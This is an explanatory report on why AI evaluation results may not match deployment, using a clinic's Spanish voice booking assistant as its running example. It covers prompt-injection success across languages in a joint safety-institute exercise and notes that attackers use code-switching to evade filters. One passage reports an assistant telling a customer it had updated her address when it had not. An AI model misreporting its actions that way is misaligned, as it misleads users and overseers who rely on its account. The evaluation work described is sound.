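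Evaluators increasingly use another language model to grade a model's answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The grader may be weak in the same languages as the model it grades.

Translation errors in a Spanish test often make a system look worse than it is, while a grader that overlooks faults in Spanish makes it look better. If a company finds no difference between its Spanish and English results, the system might perform equally well in both languages, or the two errors might have cancelled out.

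### The joint testing exercise

The most complete measurements on this topic come from an exercise that government AI safety institutes ran in the months before February 2025. Singapore led it, and institutes or government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first published a short statement, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and Vij and colleagues later published the full report.

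The institutes started from 699 prompts in five harm categories:

- jailbreaking, or prompt injection: attempts to override a model's instructions, for example to make it reveal a password (251 prompts)
- privacy (148)
- violations of intellectual property (100)
- violent crime (100)
- non-violent crime (100).

They produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, using human and machine translation checked by native speakers. Some languages received only part of the set. Singapore then ran the prompts on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). The report calls them A and B without saying which is which. One officially supports several of the languages, while the other lists only English.

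A third model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and recorded whether it was a refusal. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and not enable harm. People fluent in each language also graded the answers, and their labels overrode the model's where the two differed.

Across languages, the human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of model A's answers and 73.7% of model B's. Most other languages did slightly worse than English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15% of it. Protection against prompt injection was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, the graders accepted only about half of the answers from at least one model. On privacy, however, English had a lower acceptance rate than the best other language, by about 8% for model A and about 14% for model B.

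The table gives the share of cases in which the automatic grader and the humans disagreed, with one finding for each language.

| Language | Grader and humans disagreed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Prompt injection succeeded in 63.7% of attempts on one model, against 26.3% in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | The two models gave acceptable answers to 65% and 67% of injection prompts |
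| Farsi | 8.9% | In 21 cases the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi answer was not |
| French | 8.3% | Average acceptability was within about 1% of English |
| Korean | 6.7% | Injection succeeded 98 times in Korean only and 29 times in English only |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Unacceptable answers were about as frequent as in English |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points |
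| Malay | 5% or less | Answers sometimes drifted into Indonesian |
| English | 5% or less | Privacy caused the most disagreement |

The average difference between French and English was tiny, but some tests showed larger differences in both directions. The models did 6 to 8 percentage points better in French on one set of privacy prompts, and 8 to 10 points better in English on prompt injection. If the clinic looked only at the average, it might find this reassuring, because French is closely related to Spanish, but it would not know that its assistant was easier to manipulate in one language than in the other.

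The Korean comparison is especially informative because it uses the same prompts in both languages. On 127 prompts, the model's answers really differed and the attack worked in only one language. If language had made no difference, these prompts would have split about evenly between the two languages. They split 98 to 29, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Other differences in the report are too small to mean much. Japan's institute found that one model acceptably answered 91.7% of a set of privacy prompts in Japanese and 89.6% in English. The set had only about 48 prompts, so the difference is a single answer, and the institute asked for a larger set.

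The test did not count some failures. When prompted in Cantonese, one model answered half the prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. Annotators also marked some Telugu answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. An irrelevant answer may do no harm in a test about crime, but a reply in English does not help a patient who asks for an appointment in another language. The clinic would also have to grade the language of the reply.

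The institutes based their results on one run per language, some languages had a single annotator, and annotators could see the automatic grader's verdict before giving their own. The models are also several generations old, and the prompts were harmful requests rather than the appointment requests the clinic receives. The results are good evidence that language can change a test result by several points in either direction, but they can't show how much Spanish will affect the clinic's bookings.

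### Graders that err more in some languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported in February 2025 that its automatic results initially looked fairly similar across languages, but fluent speakers who reviewed the answers found discrepancies, especially in Telugu and Farsi. An evaluator who relied on the automatic grader might have concluded that language hardly mattered.

Japan's figures show how large the error can be. Its annotators reviewed 400 answers from each model to the crime, privacy and intellectual property prompts:

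| | Humans rejected | Grader rejected | Acceptable, by humans | Acceptable, by grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 | 41 | 80% | 90% |
| Second model | 30 | 11 | 93% | 97% |

The grader's only errors were accepting answers that the humans rejected, so grading more answers would not have made the errors cancel out. Across languages, its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

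In Kiswahili, the grader sometimes made the opposite error and marked safe answers as unsafe. In Farsi, where refusals tend to begin with an explanation, it often missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer. The size of the error also depends on what the grader is asked to judge. In French, the grader and the humans disagreed in 3% of cases on whether an answer was acceptable, but in 8% on whether an answer to the crime, privacy and intellectual property prompts was a refusal. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a grader's error in one language and subtract it from the results in another.

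Researchers seldom study this problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology. Of 650 papers that mentioned language models as judges, only 33 used them to grade answers in multilingual settings or in languages with little data. In those 33, the survey found inconsistent results, too much trust in the judge, and widespread reliance on a single judge. It also warns that judges often overestimate performance in languages with little data, where human experts are scarce and automatic grading is most tempting.

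The usual remedy is to compare the grader's scores with human scores. The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators, and says the comparison should use a representative sample. The Frontier Model Forum calls for a separate check for each language and cultural context. If the company has checked its grader only on English answers, the clinic has no reason to trust its Spanish grades.

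Human reviewers make mistakes too. South Korea's four disagreed with one another in several cases and sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again. The clinic's bookings are easier to judge because whether a patient asked for Thursday at ten is much less open to interpretation than whether an answer encourages crime.

### Translated, native and mixed-language items

If the company agrees to test in Spanish, the cheapest way is to translate its English questions. An advantage of this is that each Spanish question has an English counterpart, so a difference in results is more likely to come from the language than from the subject.

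But the difference may come from the translation instead. LILT's *Multilingual Agent Benchmarks Beyond Translation* describes an audit of multilingual agent tests. After LILT's staff corrected translation errors in the tasks by hand, success rates rose significantly. LILT concludes that existing tests often overstate the gap between English and other languages, though it still found a gap. LILT sells translation services, so it has an interest in showing that careless translation causes problems. Still, the Malay prompts show that the problem is real and that translation errors can also make a test easier.

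Translated tests can also hide a model's weaknesses. Most multilingual tests are translations of older English ones. If the English items have leaked into a model's training data, the model may do well on the translations because it has in effect seen the answers. The Frontier Model Forum calls this indirect contamination and notes that leaks are harder to detect across languages.

Even a perfect translation of an English test covers only what English speakers thought to ask. A translator would turn "in two weeks" into *en dos semanas*, but many Spanish speakers would express the same thing as *en quince días*, literally "in fifteen days". An assistant that counts fifteen days from a Thursday will book a Friday instead of a Thursday. Many patients also have two surnames, and the clinic may have filed María García López under either. A translated test would probably include neither problem.

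The institutes had this problem too. Canada's annotators translated the prompts into formal Farsi, but people may well write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. Some prompts also no longer tested what they were meant to when used in another country. One asked for a work by T. S. Eliot to see whether the model would respect copyright, but his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Vij and colleagues conclude that evaluators should ideally rewrite prompts for each language, but concede that even then it is difficult to make them equivalent.

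*Native* items are written from scratch by speakers of the language. The Forum favours them for the dangerous capabilities it studies, where they are expensive because the writer must also be an expert in a field such as biology. The clinic's receptionists already have the expertise to write items about appointments. They could write them from memory of real calls, and would include the fifteen days and the two surnames without being told to.

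A clinic is unlikely to find a ready-made test set of Spanish calls to clinics, even though Spanish has plenty of data. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), an analysis of 2,024 studies published between 2021 and 2024, finds that tests concentrate on languages with plenty of data and often represent real use poorly.

Real callers also mix languages, which linguists call code-switching. A mother might say *necesito un appointment para el checkup de mi hijo*, or switch to English to read out an insurance number. On the web, Telugu writers commonly mix in English and Hindi words. The joint exercise included some accidental mixing because the translators had to leave names and some technical terms in English. This produced sentences no native speaker would write, and for Farsi, Canada's annotators could not tell how much the mixing had affected the answers.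 The Forum advises evaluators to cover code-switching mainly because attackers use it to get past filters, but some families at a clinic also use it in ordinary conversation.

So which kind of item would the company need before it could call its test conditions similar to deployment?

| Items | What they can support |
|---|---|
| Translated from English | An estimate of how much the change of language costs, if a fluent speaker has checked the translations |
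| Written by native speakers | A claim about patients who speak Spanish throughout the call |
| Mixed-language, from real patterns of speech | A claim about patients who switch languages |

For the clinic, a claim of similarity needs native items, plus mixed-language items if patients mix languages. Translated items alone are not enough. They are still useful for finding out why a result is poor. If the assistant passes the translated items but fails the native ones, the likely problem is what callers say in Spanish and the English questions left out. If it fails both, it may simply be weak in Spanish. (Accents and speech recognition add errors that no written item can reveal.)

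The network's guide recommends that a test of a customer-facing application approximate real use in its prompt format, style of interaction and complexity of tasks. The list omits language, even though the network had devoted the largest part of its own exercise to it.

### How many Spanish items are enough

Suppose the company tests the model on 1,000 English items and 200 Spanish ones. It passes 97% of the English items and 91% of the Spanish, a difference of 6 percentage points. With so few Spanish items, part of that difference could be luck. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. It comes from the standard error of the difference:

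√(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 200) ≈ 0.021

Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 4 points on either side, so the interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the clinic can't tell whether it is negligible or serious.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 Spanish items, so testing a million more items in English would barely shrink the interval. A company therefore can't resolve doubts about Spanish by pointing to the size of its English test.

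A smaller gap needs a much larger test. If the model had passed 95% of the 200 Spanish items, the gap would be 2 points, with an interval from about −1 to 5. That is compatible with no difference at all. The network recommends a power analysis, which means working out in advance how many items a test needs to detect a given difference. For two equally large sets of separate items, the number in each language is approximately

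*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / *d*<sup>2</sup>

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two pass rates and *d* is the difference between them. The factor 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 95% standard. With English at 97%, the results are:

| Spanish pass rate | Gap | Items needed in each language |
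|---|---|---|
| 91% | 6 points | about 240 |
| 93% | 4 points | about 460 |
| 95% | 2 points | about 1,500 |
| 96% | 1 point | about 5,300 |

Matching items across languages reduces the number of items needed, because it removes the variation caused by questions that are hard in any language. Suppose 3% of items fail only in Spanish, 1% only in English and 2% in both. The gap is again 2 points, but about 780 matched pairs would be enough to detect it. This is a good reason to keep some translated items, since native items have no English counterparts and comparisons based on them need the larger numbers.

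But the clinic may not need the comparison, because its patients will not be calling in English. The failure rate in Spanish matters most, and in this example it is 9%, with an interval of about 5 to 13%. Earlier, the clinic was willing to accept two wrong bookings in every hundred calls. Some failed items, such as a clumsy but correct reply, would never lead to a wrong booking, but even the low end of that interval gives the clinic good reason to investigate before it opens the line.

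Running the same 200 items five times usefully shows how much the model's answers vary between attempts, but every run leaves out the same situations.

These calculations assume that the items and grades are correct. Suppose 6 of the 18 Spanish failures came from bad translations, and the model passed those items once someone had corrected them. The Spanish pass rate would rise to 94% and the gap would fall to 3 points, with an interval that includes zero. Suppose instead that the translations were fine but the automatic grader missed half of the Spanish failures, about the same share as the institutes' grader missed for one model in Japanese. The true number of failures would be 36, and the true pass rate would be 82%. Adding more items graded the same way would only make the wrong figure look more precise. A Spanish-speaking receptionist could find the missed failures in an afternoon by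 rereading the 182 answers marked as passes.

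## From text to speech and images

The clinic's patients will talk to the assistant, so even a good Spanish test is incomplete if the questions are typed. If native speakers wrote every question, the company would still not know how often the assistant will book the wrong hour over the telephone. How well the written results predict performance on calls depends first on how the voice system works.

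### Two designs for a voice assistant

The clinic's assistant is a *chain*, or cascade, of three programs. A speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, the language model reads the transcript and writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. The alternative is a *direct speech model*, a single network that takes in sound and produces sound.

In a chain, the company's typed test covers the middle program. Its result should hold as long as the transcript matches what the patient said. But *a las dos* means "at two" and *a las doce* means "at twelve", and if the recogniser confuses them, the model books the wrong hour without making any error of its own. The transcript also leaves out how the patient spoke. The synthesiser can fail too, for example by reading the date 3/4 as "three quarters".

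A direct speech model can in principle use the caller's tone. But it is usually a different network from the company's text model, so results from typed tests may not apply to any part of it. It also has to reply quickly, which leaves less time for reasoning. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes an application for practising difficult workplace conversations that its developers built both ways. It reports that one reply in a hundred started after more than 2.8 seconds with the direct model and more than 7.6 seconds with the chain. A patient who hears nothing for seven seconds may hang up, which cannot happen in a typed test.

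Some products combine the designs. GPT-Live-1 holds the conversation itself and passes harder work to other models, as OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* explains. A tester then has to check each model and the handover between them.

A fair comparison of the two designs uses the same language model in both. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, built such pairs for three direct models. When sorting news stories by topic, the direct model Ultravox scored 0.93 for agreement with its matching chain, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Another direct model, Qwen2-Audio, scored only 0.54 against its chain when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. A buyer therefore can't know without testing whether a direct model will behave like a chain.

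On the positive-or-negative task, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the strongest chain by 2 percentage points in clean audio but trailed it by 5.6 points when background chatter was as loud as the speaker.

### Turning a written test into audio

Developers have thousands of written questions with known answers and far fewer recordings, so they usually run the written questions through a speech synthesiser and play the audio to the system. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) calls this a growing trend and warns that such tests often lack real noise and variation in how people speak.

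OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early and influential case of testing a model that handles speech directly. OpenAI converted existing text tests to audio with its own synthesiser, Voice Engine, and graded only the words of the spoken answers, except in special tests such as those for voice cloning. This let it reuse its data sets and grading tools. On its safety tests, 95% of answers to typed prompts and 93% of answers to audio prompts were not unsafe. The model avoided needless refusals 81% of the time with text and 82% with audio. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained in text carried over well to speech.

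OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the method. A synthesiser can misread an item, so a wrong answer may not be the model's fault. Equations, code and text that relies on spacing or symbols convert badly, and OpenAI left such items out or rewrote them because it thought users were unlikely to say them aloud. It also doubted whether synthetic speech represented real users, whose intonation, background noise and cross-talk could change the model's behaviour. A transcript of the answer also doesn't show faults in the sound, such as a sudden change of voice.

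OpenAI tested accents by giving the synthesiser 27 English voice samples of speakers from a wide range of countries. Scores were marginally lower than with its standard voices, but the difference was not statistically significant. The synthesiser still read every question fluently, so the test covered how people sound but not how they put a request together. Besides the converted tests, OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers explore the model, some of them through the phone app.

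The problem with grading transcripts may still matter. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a later voice model talking nonsense two or three times in about two weeks of testing, while the log contained a normal answer. This is one person's unverified account, but the clinic can easily guard against the problem by having someone listen to a sample of the calls.

By July 2026, OpenAI had added real speech to its tests. For the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), it used recordings that people had agreed to share, alongside synthetic prompts. OpenAI also let the voice models delegate work during the tests, "matching the deployment context". It warns that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer and more ambiguous and users push harder.

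This method is clearly better than the 2024 one, but it has limits. As with its Production Benchmarks, OpenAI chose cases that its older models had handled badly, so the scores do not measure how often the model makes errors in everyday use. OpenAI also says it transcribed the recordings before generating the model's responses, but does not make clear whether the model received the audio or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test used the users' real words without their voices.

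### What a synthetic caller is worth

Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, measured how much a synthetic test reveals about real speech. They took 507 recordings of people reading Turkish sentences, had synthesisers read the same sentences, and ran both versions through several speech recognisers. They then expressed the value of each synthetic set as a number of real recordings, *n*, chosen so that

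E|*Ŵ*(*n*) − *W*| = |*W*(*S*) − *W*|

Here *W* is a recogniser's true error rate on real recordings, *Ŵ*(*n*) is the estimate from *n* recordings drawn at random, *W*(*S*) is the error rate on the synthetic set, and E is the average over many draws. If a synthetic set is worth 50 real recordings, its error rate is as far from the true one as an estimate from 50 real recordings typically is.

The whole set of 507 clips was worth about 9 real recordings when made with a standard voice from one synthesiser, and 56 with a standard voice from another. The best version imitated both the original speaker's voice and the recording's background noise and sound quality. It was worth 122 real recordings when tested on six recognisers (95% interval 49 to 239) and 70 when tested on nineteen.

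Copying the speaker's voice made the synthetic set better at identifying which sentences were hard to recognise. Adding the original sound quality brought the overall error rate closer to the real one, but only when the synthetic speech had been too easy to recognise. A third synthesiser identified the hard sentences best, but its speech was so clear that the error rate came out 10 points too low, and the set was worth only 3 recordings. These results cover only Turkish speech recognition. If they hold for Spanish, the clinic could use converted items to find out which requests cause trouble, but not how often calls will go wrong.

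In some tests the synthetic voice makes little difference. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) compares it with the voices of three people reading out 100 maths problems. One model solved 95% with the synthetic voice and an average of 95.67% with the human voices; a weaker model solved 47% and 49%. But a clearly read maths problem is an easy case. In both experiments the speakers read from a text, so neither tested spontaneous speech.

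### The same tasks typed and spoken

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the closest experiment to the clinic's situation, tested three direct speech models on 278 customer service tasks from an existing text test, such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. A language model with a synthetic voice played the customer. A speech model passed if it left the database correct and gave the customer the required information.

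The text model GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. The voice models completed 31 to 51% with clear American speech over a simulated telephone line, and 26 to 38% once Ray and colleagues added noise, varied accents and interruptions.

Speech is not responsible for the whole fall from 85%, because the voice models are different models, built to reply quickly. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length before answering, completed 54%, only 3 points more than the best voice model in clear conditions. The drop between clear and realistic speech is better evidence, since the same models did the same tasks. For the 114 retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added each difficulty separately:

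| Share of retail tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise and a poor connection | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions and stray sounds | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores by an average of 10 points, but by 18 for xAI's model and 1 for Google's. A clinic therefore can't apply the penalty measured on one product to another. The apparent gain for xAI's model when customers interrupted comes to about four tasks, which could easily be chance. The simulated customer spoke English with synthetic accents and was more patient than a real one.

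Many of the failures began when the assistants tried to identify the customer. They got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them out, and then could not continue. One assistant told a customer that it had updated her address when it had not. Both faults would matter to a clinic that has to look up María García López before it can book anything.

*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison for a chain like the clinic's, because it kept the same text model and changed only how the instructions reached it. With typed instructions, the model completed 61.8% of 351 desktop computer tasks. When people read the instructions aloud and a speech recogniser transcribed them, it completed 55.4 to 59.3%, a drop of 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the recogniser and on whether another model corrected the transcript.

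In a separate set of 60 command-line tasks, Chiba and colleagues first rewrote the instructions so that someone could say them aloud. The success rate fell from 40.8% to 36.4% with the rewritten text alone, although results varied by several percentage points between rounds. When the instructions were converted to synthetic speech and then transcribed, the rate was 24.2% with one speech recogniser and 40.8% with Gemini. A tester who compared only the original text with the final spoken result would have missed the possible loss from rewriting.

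Some of the largest performance gaps reported in the literature are probably out of date. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, found that the best text models answered 54.0% of hard questions correctly and the voice models 11.3%. They compared different commercial products and did not claim that speech itself was the cause. In October 2026, Journal du Net's *ElevenLabs lance Eleven Realtime, des modèles speech-to-speech plus rapides et plus précis* reported a score of 98.8% for a new voice model on a different test of spoken reasoning. That figure comes from coverage of a product launch, but other companies' models scored nearly as high.

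Conversation itself still seems harder. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), three of five voice agents succeeded in at most 30% of cases where a user changed a request partway through. *IHBench* (2026) points out that earlier tests of interruption mostly measured whether an assistant stopped talking, not whether it then resumed the task correctly. Patients often change their minds about the day, so the clinic would need to test whether the assistant continues correctly after such a change.

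### Typed text and pictures of text

Suppose the clinic later lets patients send a photograph of a referral letter. The company may have tested the model on similar letters as typed text, but the photograph is again a different kind of input.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same questions presented as typed text and as images of that text. On school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 94% with text to 31% with images, while GPT-5.2 scored about 96% with both. Changing only the font could change accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and handwriting lowered it the most.

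When the models received an image instead of text, they wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter and skipped the working. Misreading the image was not the main cause of their lower scores. Sun and colleagues also had models copy out the text of an image and then answer the copied text as a new question, which in effect turned a direct design into a chain. This raised InternVL3-8B's score from 43% to 88%.

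Results on real documents were mixed. GPT-5.2 did much better on questions about scientific papers when given images of the pages (77%) than when given the extracted text (52%), but it did worse with images on questions about Wikipedia articles (72%, against 98% for text). Evaluators therefore can't tell from a model's score on text whether its score on images will be higher or lower.

*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words with pictures of what they stand for. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by about 20 with more. Adding blank white images to the complete text changed accuracy by no more than 1 point, so the longer input did not cause the drop.

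### What conversion keeps and what it loses

Converting a written test item into speech preserves its wording and correct answer, so a tester can compare the two versions item by item, as with translated questions.

The conversion can't add anything the written item didn't contain. A patient might say *el jueves… no, espere, mejor el viernes* ("Thursday… no, wait, Friday is better"). A synthesiser can read this aloud, but the test won't show whether the assistant starts booking Thursday too soon unless the tester inserts a realistic pause. "I'm fine" also means something different in a frightened voice. A chain loses the tone in the transcript, but a direct model may not use it either. In Billa's tests, none of the four direct models clearly beat the best chain at recognising emotion, though Gemini did better at detecting sarcasm (68%, against 60%).

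Some written items have no reasonable spoken form, and some events in a call have no written form:

| Written item | On the telephone |
|---|---|
| "Can I come on Thursday at ten?" | Converts well, apart from tone and timing |
| An email address | The caller has to spell it |
| A table of free appointments | No natural equivalent; the assistant has to offer a few at a time |
| A web link to a booking | No equivalent, since few people would read it out |
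| None | The caller murmurs *ajá* while the assistant is talking |
| None | The caller tells a child to wait |

Lin and colleagues reduced about 22,000 items to 2,931, partly by excluding questions that depended on a diagram or table, or that asked a listener to remember too much. A company that removes items this way should recalculate its typed score on the remaining items, so that it compares scores on the same questions.

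The events in the last two rows can occur only in speech. In the τ-Voice tests, OpenAI's model reacted to nearly all the murmurs, coughs and asides that it should have ignored, while xAI's interrupted customers 84 times per hundred turns. Converting the company's typed questions to speech would not have revealed either fault.

### Testing the clinic's line

Because the clinic uses a chain, it can find out where errors arise. With the callers' consent, it could record some calls to its human receptionists and have a Spanish speaker transcribe them exactly. It would then run the model on both the human transcripts and the recogniser's transcripts of the same calls. The difference in accuracy between the two sets of bookings is the loss from speech recognition. If the model does worse on the human transcripts than on the company's typed questions, the likely reason is that patients ask for different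 things or phrase their requests differently.

The clinic should count wrong bookings instead of wrong words. Word error rate, the usual measure of a speech recogniser, gives every word the same weight. In a twenty-word request, dropping a polite *pues* counts as a 5% error, and so does writing *doce* (twelve) for *dos* (two). Chiba and colleagues found that word and character errors correlated only weakly (0.22) with whether the model completed a task. A measure of whether the details needed for the task were preserved correlated more strongly (0.47).

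A recogniser that gets most details right may still cause too many wrong bookings. Suppose each booking depends on four details (the name, date of birth, day and hour), and the recogniser gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all four right in 0.98<sup>4</sup>, or about 92%, of calls. About 8 bookings in 100 would then be wrong, but the clinic was willing to accept only two. To meet that limit, the recogniser would need to get each detail right about 99.5% of the time, even if the model made no mistakes.

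The assistant can do better than this by reading the appointment back so the patient can correct mistakes. Recorded requests can't test how well that works, because a recorded caller can't respond. The clinic also needs volunteers to make complete calls over an ordinary telephone line, in their own words, interrupting and changing their minds as patients do. If it later replaces the chain with a direct speech model, it will have to repeat these calls, and the company's results from typed tests may be for a network the clinic no longer uses.

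## Tools, surrounding software and permissions

An assistant that understands every caller can still fail to make an appointment, because it also has to look up free times, choose one and enter it in the calendar under the right name. It does this through a *harness*, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory and passes on its actions. The company tested its model with almost no harness, so this part of the job remains untested.

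### What a harness supplies

A language model only produces text, so to check the calendar, the clinic's model writes a request in an agreed format. The harness sends the request to the calendar program and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model answers the caller or the harness stops it. The engineer who builds the harness makes several choices that can each change how many calls end in a correct booking.

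| Part of the harness | In the clinic | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A page on opening hours and who may book | Without a rule about children, the assistant books a child with a doctor who sees only adults |
| Tool definitions | The calendar's commands and the format of each | If a command expects the month first, 3/4 becomes 4 March instead of 3 April |
| Memory | How much of the call the model can still read | The assistant offers Thursday again after the patient has refused it |
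| Retries | What happens when the calendar doesn't respond | A second attempt rescues the booking or makes it twice |
| Time and cost limits | How long the model may work before it must reply | A short limit cuts off the search for a free time, and a long one leaves the caller in silence |

A test harness that is simpler than the deployed one can make the system look worse than it is and still hide errors. Suppose the calendar fails to respond to 5% of requests, and the deployed software retries each failed request once. If the failures are independent, only 0.25% of requests (0.05 × 0.05) fail both times. A test without retries would count many failures that patients never notice. But sometimes the calendar records the booking and only the confirmation is lost. The retry then books the patient twice, an error that can't occur in a test without retries.

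### The same model in two harnesses

The clearest measurement of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. People can solve every game, but not everyone does so efficiently, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

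*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 3 September 2026) reports two scores for the same model on the same games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

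The two headline scores also differ in how much reasoning the model was set to do. The full results make a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. The best and worst effort settings were 45 points apart with the Standard harness but only 3 apart with the Provider Adapter, so a tester who had results from only one harness would give a clinic the wrong advice about whether to pay for more reasoning with the other. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,300 instead of $26,100.

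OpenAI had investigated the cause in July, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced Sol's low scores to two features of the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own model, and the two scores don't show how much each change contributed. ARC Prize's later results for Astra make OpenAI's general explanation more credible.

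### Which score to use

ARC Prize recommends the Standard harness for comparing models from different providers, because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. According to OpenAI, keeping the reasoning and summarising the history best match real use in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product. For users of those products, the higher score therefore comes from the test setting that is closer to their own use.

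Mixing scores from the two harnesses leads to bad comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The outlet had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

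Using the same harness for every model can still put some at a disadvantage, such as a model trained to rely on earlier reasoning that the harness discards. But if each provider supplies its own harness, a buyer can't tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the model. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them, which seems the best solution.

The clinic's system has a third harness, built by whoever connected the model to the telephone and calendar. A five-minute call is far shorter than 175,000 characters, so losing old messages would hardly matter, but losing the model's reasoning might. If the model rejects ten o'clock because the doctor is away, and the harness discards that reasoning, the model may offer ten o'clock again two sentences later. The clinic should ask its supplier which settings it uses and run its own test calls with those settings.

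ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such tools.

### Changing one setting at a time

Not every change to a harness has such a large effect. The network of safety institutes that had tested models in ten languages ran a further exercise on agents in 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report the results. In one half of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two openly available models 119 security puzzles. They allowed ten attempts at each puzzle, and then varied the settings separately:

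| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect on success |
| Removing one of the main tools | No significant effect in the combined analysis, though success fell somewhat |
| Doubling the limit on text processed, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost no additional successes |
| Making the model's choices more random | One model did worse, while the other was largely unaffected |

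The models coped with the loss of a tool because they could reach the same software another way. For example, when the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, the models ran Python through the command line. This took much more work. On one set of puzzles, the amount of text processed rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. Success rates alone would not have shown this increase, which would mean higher bills for customers and longer pauses for telephone callers.

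This probably explains why the effects were so much smaller than in ARC-AGI-3. The institutes removed one way to access a piece of software, whereas the Standard harness removes reasoning that a model can recover only through its notes. If the calendar tool used by the clinic's assistant had no command for cancelling appointments, the assistant would have no other way to cancel them. A tester should therefore look first for differences that the model can't work around.

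One of the two models reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, but a higher limit didn't help because the model had mostly been repeating itself. This finding may not apply to current models. AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, warns that tests with a low limit could understate what more capable models can do.

Some failures came from the test itself. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files and failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions misnamed a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. The models could still have solved the affected puzzles by other routes, so the faults don't account for all of these failures. Even so, evaluators need to read the records of failed runs before blaming the model.

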